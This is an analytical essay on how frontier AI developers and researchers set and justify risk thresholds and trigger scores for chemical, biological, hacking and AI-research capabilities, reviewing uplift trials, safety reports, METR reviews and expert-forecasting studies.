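Amazon's safety framework sets a threshold in advance, at "material uplift". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' policies, objected that the company had not defined how much uplift was material. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) supplied a definition in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* and tested it with 527 non-experts.

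The participants wrote attack plans in one of four domains: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. Some used a model from the start. Others had only the internet, and some of those returned on a second day to improve their plan with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved a model. Uplift counted as material only if the model group's advantage was statistically significant and at least 10% of the grading scale, both for writing a new plan and for improving an old one.

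Only the radiological domain met this definition. Amazon changed the model's training and its content filters, and in a repeat of the test, the model no longer exceeded the limits.

In several ways this is the best of the planning trials. It was large, and the rule was set before the results, so nobody could adjust the line to fit the model. The rule also guards against mistaking noise for uplift. The weak point is the 10%, which Gupta and colleagues say makes an improvement "substantive" but don't connect to any amount of harm. They chose two of their supplementary cutoffs through discussion with experts. Another is based on comparing the graders' estimates of success with how often real attempts have succeeded, which at least ties it to something outside the trial.

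The choice between a difference and a ratio can also reverse a verdict. On Amazon's scale for the estimated chance that an attack would succeed, a rise from 2% to 11% is more than fivefold but falls short of the 10-point threshold. A rise from 60% to 70% meets it, although the ratio is less than 1.2. Both verdicts would be reversed under Anthropic's marks, which are ratios. Sonnet 4's gain of 17 points in the 2025 trial would have been large enough for Amazon's rule, but its ratio of 1.70 was well under Anthropic's 2.8. Neither company has explained why danger should follow the measure it uses.

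Without an agreed line, people can easily mistake a failure to find uplift for evidence that there is none. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan using either Beam or a competing model, Kimi K3. Beam's developers used the result as one input to their assessment of the model's added risk. They acknowledge that the result was not statistically significant and that one outlier affected it, but still conclude "that neither model offers material bio uplift". A small, noisy trial can't support that conclusion. Participants also relied only on the model they were assigned, so the comparison can suggest which model helps more, but not how much either helps beyond what the internet provides.

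In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) looked for a minimum threshold that all developers could share, but judged the evidence on biological risk too limited to support a numerical one. More trials would help, but they can't replace the decision about how much risk to tolerate, because even the size of a trial depends on that decision.

Suppose that 6.6% of novices succeed with the internet alone, as in the Active Site trial, and that a model makes success 1.4 times as likely. To have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the uplift is below 2.8, a researcher would need about 390 people in each group. If the line were at 2, the researcher would need almost 1,500 in each group.

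## Developers' reports: which trigger scores come with a reason

Developers usually publish a safety report with each major model, so outsiders can look there for the reasoning that connects a test result to a decision. The reports from spring 2025 contained many results and decisions, but often little reasoning to connect them.

OpenAI wrote that its o3 model was close to being able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which would meet the company's High threshold. Of the four biology tests OpenAI reported, o3 scored near the maximum on one and matched or beat human experts on the others. OpenAI did not explain why these results placed o3 just below the threshold rather than above it. It also concluded that its models were not dangerously capable at hacking because they did not do well enough on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver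 breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string. Its Deep Research system had solved 70% of these challenges without using the internet, and OpenAI did not state what percentage would have been enough.

Other developers left similar gaps. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 generally did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks. It did not say that the older model had already passed two of them, or what result would have been worrying. In its only test of AI research ability, Google DeepMind first allowed one attempt per task and reported a score of about 0.15. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the result was about 0.72. If the trigger had been 0.5, the model would have reached it only with several attempts.

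Later reports fixed part of this. Two of them, Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, appeared in the same week of September 2026. The table shows what each company gives for each risk.

| Risk area | Evidence that the test measures the ability | Trigger score | Reason given for the trigger | Result that would change the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
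| Known chemical and biological weapons (Anthropic) | Virologists wrote and took one of the tests | None; marks of 0.221 and 0.80 for "notable" scores | Experts' average for 0.221; none for 0.80 | None stated; Anthropic assumes the model has reached the threshold |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons (Anthropic) | Experts rate the model's help; graders compare teams of specialists and generalists | None | None needed | The disappearance of certain weaknesses |
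| AI research: pace (Anthropic) | An index of many benchmarks, and internal measures that are mostly secret | Sustained twofold acceleration caused by AI | An example of "dramatic" acceleration | A sustained doubling |
| AI research: replacing staff (Anthropic) | Real problems that its engineers solved in the past | 85% on a test called CoBench | A model able to replace research staff should score at least this | A score of 85% would remove one argument for clearing the model |
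| Hacking (Anthropic) | Attacks on real software, checked mechanically | None; two tiers defined in words | None needed | Complete operations, without human help, that use novel methods |
| Hacking (OpenAI) | Automated tests, among other evidence | None in the definition of the threshold | None needed | GPT-6 Astra already meets the threshold |

The STREAM reporting standard, which calls for developers to justify their score ranges, covers chemical and biological tests, but its questions make sense for any risk. Only the CoBench mark is well justified, because Anthropic connects it to the wording of its own threshold. The 0.221 mark has a source but no link to danger, and the twofold mark has no argument behind it. Novel weapons and hacking have no trigger score, so the whole case depends on how people apply a written description.

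### Hacking: a test close to the harm

A test can sample dangerous hacking much more directly than an attack with a biological weapon, because the model can actually break into real software on a test machine. One of Anthropic's tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the component that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. It divides an attack into 16 steps, from causing a crash to taking full control, and a program checks each step automatically. The checks change between runs, so a model can't pass by memorising an answer. Mythos 5.1 completed an average of 11.8 steps per attempt.

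This is much better evidence about measurement than Anthropic published for Opus 4, but it still can't show which tier the model belongs in. In Anthropic's Tier 1, a model gives meaningful technical help with known attack methods but depends on people to complete large operations. In Tier 2, it conducts whole operations by itself, develops novel attacks and adapts to stay inside a system. ExploitBench gives the model both the flawed software and the patch that repairs it, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can find a new flaw or run an operation from start to finish. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1, "getting closer to Tier 2", and added safeguards anyway.

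Two days later OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the level above High. It had rated earlier models High, and had written before the release that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. OpenAI counts a model as Critical if it can find unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. A model also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

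The two companies could agree about how dangerous the best models are and still reach different verdicts, because they set their thresholds at different levels of ability. A model that could attack many systems without help, but could not manage an entire operation, would meet OpenAI's first condition and stay in Anthropic's Tier 1. The labels are therefore little help in judging which model is better at hacking.

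OpenAI's definition is also imprecise in places, since "many" is as vague as Amazon's "material" uplift. In its announcement, OpenAI described the result more loosely, as finding and exploiting flaws "without a person guiding each step". Someone who sets up the tools and restarts the model after a failure is intervening, but is not guiding each step. OpenAI may have used the looser wording only to be clear to general readers. If it did apply that wording, it erred towards caution, since a looser definition makes a model easier to rate as Critical.

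A missing trigger score matters less when a developer concludes that a model is dangerous, because one convincing demonstration may be enough to show that the model can do something. To show that a model lacks a capability, a developer needs to know which results would have been worrying.

Anthropic's card also reports that a version of Mythos 5.1 without the training to refuse harmful requests scored within the range that the company associates with Tier 2 for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appears to be saturated and the model was influencing simulated people. Both are good reasons to doubt the high score. But if the test can't show that a model has reached Tier 2, the range was never a usable trigger, and Anthropic would have done better to explain this before a model scored within it.

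### AI research: is it twice as fast?

Anthropic's threshold for AI research concerns models that could make the field move dangerously fast. It is reached if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five, or if AI could dramatically speed up AI progress.

CoBench tests whether a model could replace staff. The model gets a copy of Anthropic's code, logs and internal messages from some past date, and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Another model grades the answer against the cause the engineers found. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and perhaps much more.

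Anthropic's 85% mark has the right form for clearing a model, because the company presents it as a score that a dangerous model would certainly reach. However, the figure is the company's opinion, and it doesn't say how its own engineers would score under the same conditions. This matters less while models score far below the mark. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives scores of 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2, so a critic would have to argue for a mark in the low sixties to reverse the verdict. Two more gains as large as the one between these models would take a model past 85%, and the reason for choosing that figure would then matter a great deal.

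Anthropic's threshold for the pace of progress is a sustained doubling caused by AI, and the estimates are already very close to it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

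METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An early-warning threshold should come before the danger, so a model can cross it while the risk is low. The low risk therefore could not be used as evidence that the models had not yet crossed the threshold.

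METR also made its own estimate, using benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training figures and interviews with staff, but without trying the unreleased models. According to Brinsa, most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A rate 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one would not have surprised them. The benchmark part of the estimate was 1.9 times, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other plausible assumptions about task difficulty gave values from 1.1 to 2.9.

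Even a precise estimate of the pace would leave several choices that can move the result across the line:

- **The earlier period.** METR noted that Anthropic may have progressed rather slowly before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger. If a typical earlier pace was 10% higher than the measured one, an acceleration of 1.9 becomes about 1.7.
- **The share that AI caused.** METR's subjective estimate was that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October. If progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the extra, then AI alone has raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one. On this reading, the total would have to reach 2.25 before Anthropic's mark applied.
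- **What counts as sustained.** Anthropic reads its benchmark index as showing a single jump, with the model Claude Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the old rate. METR found that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible.

Staff surveys can't settle the matter, because they measure productivity rather than overall progress. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but the company put the effect on progress at less than twofold. *Autonomy Threat Models*, an online summary of the model's card, attributes the gap to diminishing returns. Suppose progress grows with the square root of productivity, so that a fourfold gain doubles the pace. In informal polls in October, staff put their gain at about twelvefold, which would make the pace about 3.5 times as fast. If returns diminish somewhat faster, the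 same gain could mean only a doubling. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but the conversion would be uncertain even if every answer were accurate.

None of this explains why the threshold is a doubling of pace, at which a year of progress takes six months. Whether that is too fast depends on whether people can also do a year's work on safeguards in six months. If they can't, a smaller acceleration might already be too much. Doubling is probably a clear example of a dramatic change, which would be a reasonable way to choose an early warning but not a reason to treat 1.97 as reassuring.

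Readers can check very little of this themselves. METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz, writing a few days after METR published its estimate, rejected Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold either.

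METR had found a different problem in May, when it reviewed the corresponding part of Anthropic's February report. It agreed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but wrote that Anthropic's evidence was "inadequate to establish this". The evidence included a staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR recommended a larger sample and more detailed answer options, and thought the argument overlooked how much AI might speed up research before automating all of it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the original evidence alone, but was persuaded by later information, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

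METR was equally careful about its tests of Mythos 5.1. Over ten working days, it gave the model three research tasks and reviewed its scores on 212 benchmarks. It found the model very strong where feedback was clear and plentiful, and below expert level where a task required judgment. Anthropic's summary fairly describes these findings as consistent with its own assessment of low risk, but METR stated that its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold".

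### The case for overall judgment

Anthropic's main reply to complaints about missing triggers is that it no longer relies much on triggers. According to *Section 2*, another online summary of the Mythos Preview card, the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on whether a model is above or below a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk.

Anthropic has some experience to support this. Recent models have passed the highest human scores on many of its automated tests of AI research, but staff who use the models every day don't find them close to replacing senior researchers. If the human scores had been binding triggers, they would have raised a false alarm. Anthropic has stopped running those tests. Critics could reply that it dropped them just as the results became unwelcome, but METR found that the model's judgment is below expert level, which gives the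 decision some outside support.

For known weapons (CB-1), Anthropic relies on overall judgment. It says it is hard to be fully confident that Mythos 5.1 passes the threshold, but the model is generally more capable than earlier ones the company already treated as having passed. It therefore gets the same protections, including automatic filters on conversations and limits on who can bypass them. This rule avoids the worst form of the error, because no low score can clear a model, but it leads to more false alarms.

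The rule compares each model with an earlier one, which is safe only because the earlier one was flagged. If Anthropic cleared each model because it was only slightly more capable than the last one it had cleared, a long series of small increases could pass any threshold. Mowshowitz worries about this for CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. He thinks Anthropic's overall judgments have mostly led to good decisions, but doubts that the method would catch a decisive improvement in advance.

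### What decided CB-2

Anthropic's June judgment on Mythos 5 was close. In September, it found that Mythos 5.1 had made modest gains but still could not replace rare weapons experts, the capability that CB-2 requires.

Experts who tried to plan an attack with Mythos 5.1 rated its help from 0 to 4. A 4 is described as rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. This closely matches the wording of the threshold, so a 4 is in effect a trigger with a good reason behind it. Anthropic points out that no expert has yet rated a model that high. But the ratings are few and vary greatly. Two chemistry experts compared the model to a knowledgeable expert, which fits the description of a 3, and another gave it 0. With that much disagreement among three experts, neither a single 4 nor the absence of one is strong evidence. Anthropic doesn't state how many 4s it would take to meet the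 threshold.

The September exercise with teams was on a defensive problem in plant disease, like the one in June. The two teams with specialists scored slightly higher than the three with general microbiologists, but the graders could not reliably tell which was which. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic accepted the organisers' view that the model largely closed the gap in expertise, which sounds close to the definition of CB-2. The verdict still didn't change, so this exercise can't have been what decided it. (There is a fair defence: the plant specialists were not among the few people in the world who could design a novel weapon.)

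Anthropic based its decision on weaknesses that experts found in the model. In June it had emphasised poor open-ended ideas and poor strategic judgment. In September it named two more that it considered disqualifying: the model sometimes misrepresents the conclusions of published research, and it gives confident estimates and plans that ignore practical limits. These weaknesses are evidence about ability, and listing them tells readers more than a verdict alone. But if any one of them is enough to keep a model below the threshold, a model has to overcome all four to cross it, and each new round of testing can add to the list. Human experts also misjudge research and make impractical plans, so Anthropic would have to say how rare these mistakes must become before they stop being disqualifying.

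The experts mostly used an earlier version of the model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic suspects that this version's weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced than those of the final version, and says this modestly reduces its confidence in the measurement.

The outside reviewers who questioned the model's budget on the sequence-design test agreed in September, based on the public evidence, that Mythos 5.1 probably does not reach CB-2. Their agreement adds limited support because they relied on Anthropic's account of what its experts had found. They estimated that fewer than ten experts might have been involved, and criticised Anthropic for not asking an outside body to assess the chemical and biological risks, although it had asked METR to do so for AI research.

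### Where the line went

Anthropic's strongest defence is that its CB-2 decision changed little in practice. Anthropic judged both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 to be below the threshold but still restricted access to some sensitive biology research for both, so the public had some extra protection if that judgement was wrong.

But this means Anthropic was also using a lower line than CB-2. Claude Opus 5 was below it and did not get the extra restrictions, while Mythos 5 was above it. The automated tests can't have set that line. The two models' scores on the virology questions differ by a few hundredths, and their order depends on the version of the test. On the sequence-design test, Anthropic called Opus 5 the previous best model. Someone judged that Mythos 5 was different enough to need more protection. That may well have been right, but a reader can't tell what the difference was or how to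 apply the same judgment to the next model.

Overall judgment therefore still requires a line. It prevents a single convenient score from deciding the matter, but it replaces a number that outsiders can criticise with a standard that only the judges know and may change without noticing. Anthropic also rewrote its thresholds for AI research and novel weapons before the August report. Mowshowitz thinks the new wording for novel weapons is narrower, because it covers only whether a model can replace scarce experts and not other ways it might help. He expects any leading developer to change a threshold if its model crosses it harmlessly, and to act on an obviously risky model even if the threshold is technically uncrossed. He would prefer companies to honour the threshold they wrote, even when it seems wrong, because a commitment they can reinterpret afterwards does not bind them.

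Thresholds that describe a complete catastrophe also favour the verdict "not crossed". Nobody can responsibly test a whole catastrophe, so all evidence of danger is partial. Judges have to connect all the parts to conclude that a model has crossed the threshold, but they need to find only one missing part to conclude that it has not. This can bias even judges who are trying to be honest.

A possible remedy, raised in the June debate about Mythos 5, is to add warning levels below the main threshold. Developers would tie these levels to measurements, such as how long an exercise takes with the model or how often a person has to correct it, and commit in advance to a response. Partial evidence would then be enough to act on, and anyone who wanted to do nothing would have to explain why.

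According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent summary of the company's updated policy, new "Tracked Capability Levels" lead to assessment and proportionate safeguards before a model reaches one of the company's main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels. Google DeepMind already used an alert threshold for hacking. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' policies, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that alert threshold but not the critical level.

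A warning level needs its own threshold. Suppose a developer had promised more safeguards once graders estimated that an exercise would take ten working days to reproduce without the model. Mythos 5.2, at 15 days, would have reached that threshold, and Opus 5.5, at 8.4, would not. Neither would have reached a threshold of 20 days. The results give no reason to prefer either threshold. But if a warning leads only to more testing or modest safeguards, a false alarm does little harm, which is a reason to set the trigger low, as in the worked example of three triggers on one test. People can then agree on a rough figure more easily than on the exact point at which a model becomes catastrophic.

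Developers who prefer overall judgment could also test it by giving the same evidence to a second group and seeing whether it reaches the same verdict, as with licensing panels. METR's work on AI research is the closest example so far. With access to much of Anthropic's private evidence, METR agreed with the company about the risk but was less sure that the models were below the threshold.

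## Studies that link a score to harm

To defend a trigger score by its consequences, a developer has to estimate the chance that a person succeeds at something harmful with the help of a model that gets that score. Multiplying that chance by the number of attempts in a year and the damage each success does gives the expected annual harm. The developer then has to decide how much expected harm is tolerable. Validating the test supports the score itself, but not the harm estimate or the decision about what is tolerable.

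Suppose five people a year attempt some harmful act, and each has a 1% chance of success without AI. Suppose also that everyone has agreed to tolerate at most 0.05 extra successes a year, or one every 20 years. If a model multiplies each person's chance of success by U, the number of extra successes a year is:

5 × 0.01 × (U − 1)

Suppose five people a year attempt an attack, each with a 0.01 chance of success without the model, and the model multiplies that chance by U, the uplift. The expected number of extra successes a year is then 0.05 × (U − 1). If the limit is 0.05 extra successes a year, uplift up to 2 is acceptable. If only one person a year makes an attempt, the extra successes are 0.01 × (U − 1), and uplift up to 6 is acceptable. The test and the model's effect on each person are the same in both cases, but the acceptable uplift depends on the number of attackers, which no evaluation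 of a model can measure.

A model might also lead more people to try. If attempts rose from five a year to ten, successes would double from 0.05 to 0.10 a year even with no uplift, which would use up the whole tolerance. An uplift trial can't detect this, because the researchers choose how many people take part.

Turning a limit on uplift into a trigger score requires knowing how uplift rises with the score. Suppose two researchers agree that a model scoring 20 out of 100 gives no help (an uplift of 1). One thinks uplift rises by 1 for every 10 points above 20, and the other thinks it rises by 1 for every 20 points.

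| Attempts a year | Highest acceptable uplift | Trigger if 10 points add 1 | Trigger if 20 points add 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 30 | 40 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 45 | 70 |
| 1 | 6 | 70 | None on the scale |

### From a benchmark to a chance of success

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried to connect a benchmark to one step of a cyberattack in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. In their scenario, criminals have to develop malware and get it running on the systems of one of the largest American companies. Professional forecasters had estimated a 25% chance of success at this step without AI.

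The researchers took five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag challenges. The fastest human team took 7 minutes to solve the easiest and 5.5 hours to solve the hardest. For each task, cybersecurity experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if that task were the hardest the model could solve.

Of the 20 experts invited, seven answered every question, and the researchers excluded two of them because they had misunderstood what was asked. The other five experts' estimates put the chance at 30–35% with the models of early 2025 and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. These estimates correspond to uplifts of 1.2 to 1.4 and 1.6 to 2.6, respectively.

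Much of the spread came from a disagreement between two discussion groups. For the fourth task, the three experts in Group A gave final estimates of 55%, 60% and 60%, while both experts in Group B gave 33%. Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that solves hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware development is much messier than a self-contained puzzle. If a developer's limit were a 50% chance of success, Group A's estimates would exceed it by the fourth task and Group B's would not. Checking Cybench's questions more carefully would not settle the disagreement, because both groups were looking at the same questions.

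The discussions may have reinforced the split. Before Group A's discussion, its members' estimates for the fourth task ranged from 40% to 60%, so an expert's final answer probably depended partly on which group they had joined.

Murray and colleagues acknowledged that the sample was small and the time per task was short, at about 15 minutes. Some participants felt that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty nudged their estimates upwards. Others made different assumptions about the company's defences, or about whether the model could solve a task once or every time. The researchers concluded that building more capture-the-flag challenges would not help, and recommended evaluations closer to the harm, such as uplift studies.

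A successor study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), extended the method from one step to nine whole scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each scenario, Murray and colleagues estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. They then asked how each quantity would change as models solved harder tasks on Cybench and on BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws. They had no data linking benchmark scores to these quantities. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains that a direct mapping from ability to risk would be preferable, but that expert judgment has to stand in for it, as in the nuclear industry.

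The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. A single scenario, ransomware against a smaller company, required each expert to give up to 50 estimates, with reasons and ranges, in each of two rounds. The researchers therefore had a language model play five different experts for the other eight scenarios.

The human experts agreed fairly well about probabilities, but much less about quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Part of the contrast between probabilities and quantities may arise because a probability can't exceed 1. The growing disagreement is a problem for anyone setting a trigger, because the models that matter most are those that solve the hardest tasks.

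The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. Across the whole ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. A developer who used the simulated experts would therefore accept a considerably higher score.

The results suggested that the best AI systems of 2025 already raised the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. Expected harm fell in the other two, which the researchers attribute partly to the simulated experts' tendency to give ranges that were too narrow. Phishing showed the largest increase, although neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people.

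Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers to help experts find exactly where they disagree. The numbers work well for this because someone who rejects a trigger can say whether they doubt the number of attackers, the chance of success or the damage.

### From uplift to epidemics

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) modeled what a given trial result would mean for the risk that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. The model has six parameters: the number of people with each kind of training, the share who could make a virus, the share the authorities would stop, the number who would try, how often an attack would cause an epidemic, and how many people would die.

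Righetti considered a hypothetical trial in which AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and assumed that AI could also help produce satisfactory attack plans. He estimated that, with no further safeguards, the annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. His 90% range for deaths with AI runs from 1,200 to 305,000.

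In Righetti's model, the number of people able to make such a virus rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold. This is partly because he assumes the newly capable people are less likely to try than trained specialists. The rates he assumes for trying are all below one person in a million a year, and testing an AI model doesn't measure them.

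Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) reviewed Righetti's analysis and made their own estimates. Their median estimate was a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, close to Righetti's, but they may have anchored on his analysis.

Righetti concludes that the harm in his scenario would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. This is a reason to set a threshold at that trial result, and a better one than most developers have published. But a developer who has only a benchmark score must still work out whether a model with that score would produce that trial result.

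Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. A trigger based on the experts' answer would therefore have gone off before the study came out.

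Later forecasts don't show the predicted jump. Some months afterwards, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the median risk was still 0.3%. The two surveys don't strictly conflict, because the respondents were different and the event in the later survey also included outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. A test result may also seem more alarming while it is hypothetical.

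The same 77 people also estimated the risk given a possible result from a repeat of the Active Site laboratory trial. Their median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7% if 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, an uplift of 5. The formula in the invented example would make the harm five times as large. The forecasters presumably expected a smaller rise because some outbreaks would come from accidents or from people who need no help.

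The people who made these forecasts had also greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI in the real trial, where 5% did. The virologists were furthest off, predicting 40%, and the superforecasters were closest, predicting 16%. Specialists who know what a benchmark tests may therefore be poor judges of what a novice can do with a model that passes it, though a single trial is limited evidence.

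Of the 65 forecasters who learned the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Beforehand, the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. That range narrowed considerably afterwards, but the forecasters had also seen one another's estimates, so they may have converged without becoming more accurate.

### A trigger for hacking

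Hacking should be easier to model because there are records of real attacks. Anterola and colleagues estimated that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the harm from cyberattacks. They compared this with $1 billion, the figure in California's definition of a catastrophic incident, although the law applies it to a single incident, not a year. Existing harm, which they put at $500 billion a year, could be as low as $100 billion, but the added harm would still be more than ten times the $1 billion figure.

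That is a fairly strong argument against releasing such a model to everyone without safeguards, but a much weaker one against restricted release. To stay under $1 billion, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what open release would give them, and nobody has measured whether vetting customers achieves that. Anterola and colleagues chose the values for their model themselves and left out the help that AI gives defenders.

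Anterola and colleagues set their proposed trigger independently of this estimate. The trigger applies when a model completes a 32-step simulated attack on a company network at a rate distinguishable from zero, with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens. No model had completed the whole attack before 2026, when GPT-5.5 did so in two attempts out of ten and Mythos Preview in six. They write that the case for the trigger "does not depend on the dollar calculation", because the change from never finishing to sometimes finishing is important by itself.

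This cutoff has the same appeal as the natural break in scores that the New York court would have accepted, because everyone can see it and nobody has to defend choosing 5% over 10%. But about 73% of the estimated harm comes from phishing, email fraud and ordinary malware, which the test doesn't cover, so a model could do a lot of the damage without completing the simulated attack.

The rule also has a statistical flaw. To keep one lucky run from triggering it, the rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the chosen interval, a single success is enough. One success in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.25%. A model that succeeds only 5% of the time would have a 40% chance of triggering the rule in ten attempts.

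For biological weapons, the researchers could not check a model of the harm against experience because sophisticated attacks are so rare. For AI research, they looked for a threshold compatible with the wording that three companies had already adopted, rather than modeling harm. They arrived at AI progress five times faster than the trend for at least three months. Anthropic now uses a doubling, which would come much sooner. Neither threshold is based on an estimate of what people could safely cope with.

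### Setting the trigger low

Given such wide ranges, a developer might set the trigger low and stop arguing about exactly where it belongs. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) sensibly recommends adequate margins of safety and thresholds that are "good, not perfect". But choosing a margin still requires an estimate of the score at which the risk becomes unacceptable, just as an engineer must estimate a bridge's load before designing it to carry three times as much.

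Suppose the dangerous level on a test could be anywhere from 30 to 70. A developer who takes the midpoint and subtracts a margin of 10 gets a trigger of 40, but a score of 30 may already be dangerous. Raman and colleagues note that estimates for rare catastrophes may produce a very broad range instead of a single threshold. The developer then has to subtract the margin from the bottom of the range, and needs a reason to think the bottom is 30 and not 15.

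Google DeepMind uses safety buffers because models improve between evaluations. Shah and colleagues describe a buffer as an amount of progress, measured in months or in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods). A model passes only if it is at least one buffer short of the threshold. The time between evaluations gives a good reason for the buffer's size. A developer who tests every four months, for example, needs a buffer of at least four months' progress.

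The approach assumes, as Shah and colleagues state, that abilities grow without sudden jumps as developers add computing power and research. It also relies on the threshold being in the right place. If the dangerous level is a year of progress lower than the developer thinks, a four-month buffer is too short to make up for the error.

A better defence of a low trigger is that misses are much worse than false alarms, as in the least-cost calculation. The developer then has to say how much worse. In the invented test where harmless models average 40 and dangerous ones 60, suppose that 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous. Lowering the trigger from 40 to 30 prevents about two misses and adds about 307 false alarms, or roughly 140 for each miss prevented. A developer who considers a miss more than about 140 times as bad as a false alarm should accept the lower trigger, and doesn't need to claim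 that models become dangerous at 30.

For catastrophic harms, a miss may be so much worse than a false alarm that the test stops being useful. Righetti values the added deaths in his scenario at about $100 billion a year. If safeguards would prevent all of this harm and a false alarm costs the developer $100 million, a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. If half of all models are also dangerous, the least-cost trigger is about 15.5, which flags 99% of the harmless models, so the developer might as well skip the test and protect every model.

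Uncertainty about the harm also makes the trigger very uncertain. The top of Righetti's range for deaths is about 250 times the bottom, and changing the cost of a miss by that factor moves the least-cost trigger in the invented test by about 28 points.

Safeguards would prevent only part of the harm. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the median expert put the annual epidemic risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if developers also blocked attempts to bypass their models' refusals and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. A developer can't impose that legal requirement, so its own safeguards would presumably achieve only part of this reduction.

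False alarms can also do harm beyond lost revenue. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) warn that an evaluation that is too strict may restrict useful models and lose people's trust by the time a real danger appears. If a trigger has flagged hundreds of harmless models, staff may be slow to believe it when it flags a dangerous one.

Gekker and colleagues recommend fixing thresholds when designing an evaluation, before there are any results. The designers start from the decision the evaluation will inform, choose the threats relevant to it, identify the abilities an attacker would most need, and then set the level at which each ability becomes dangerous. The level should be reasonably easy to measure, and experts should be able to agree on whether a model has reached it. There should also be a reason to think that a model at that level makes the threat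 more likely.

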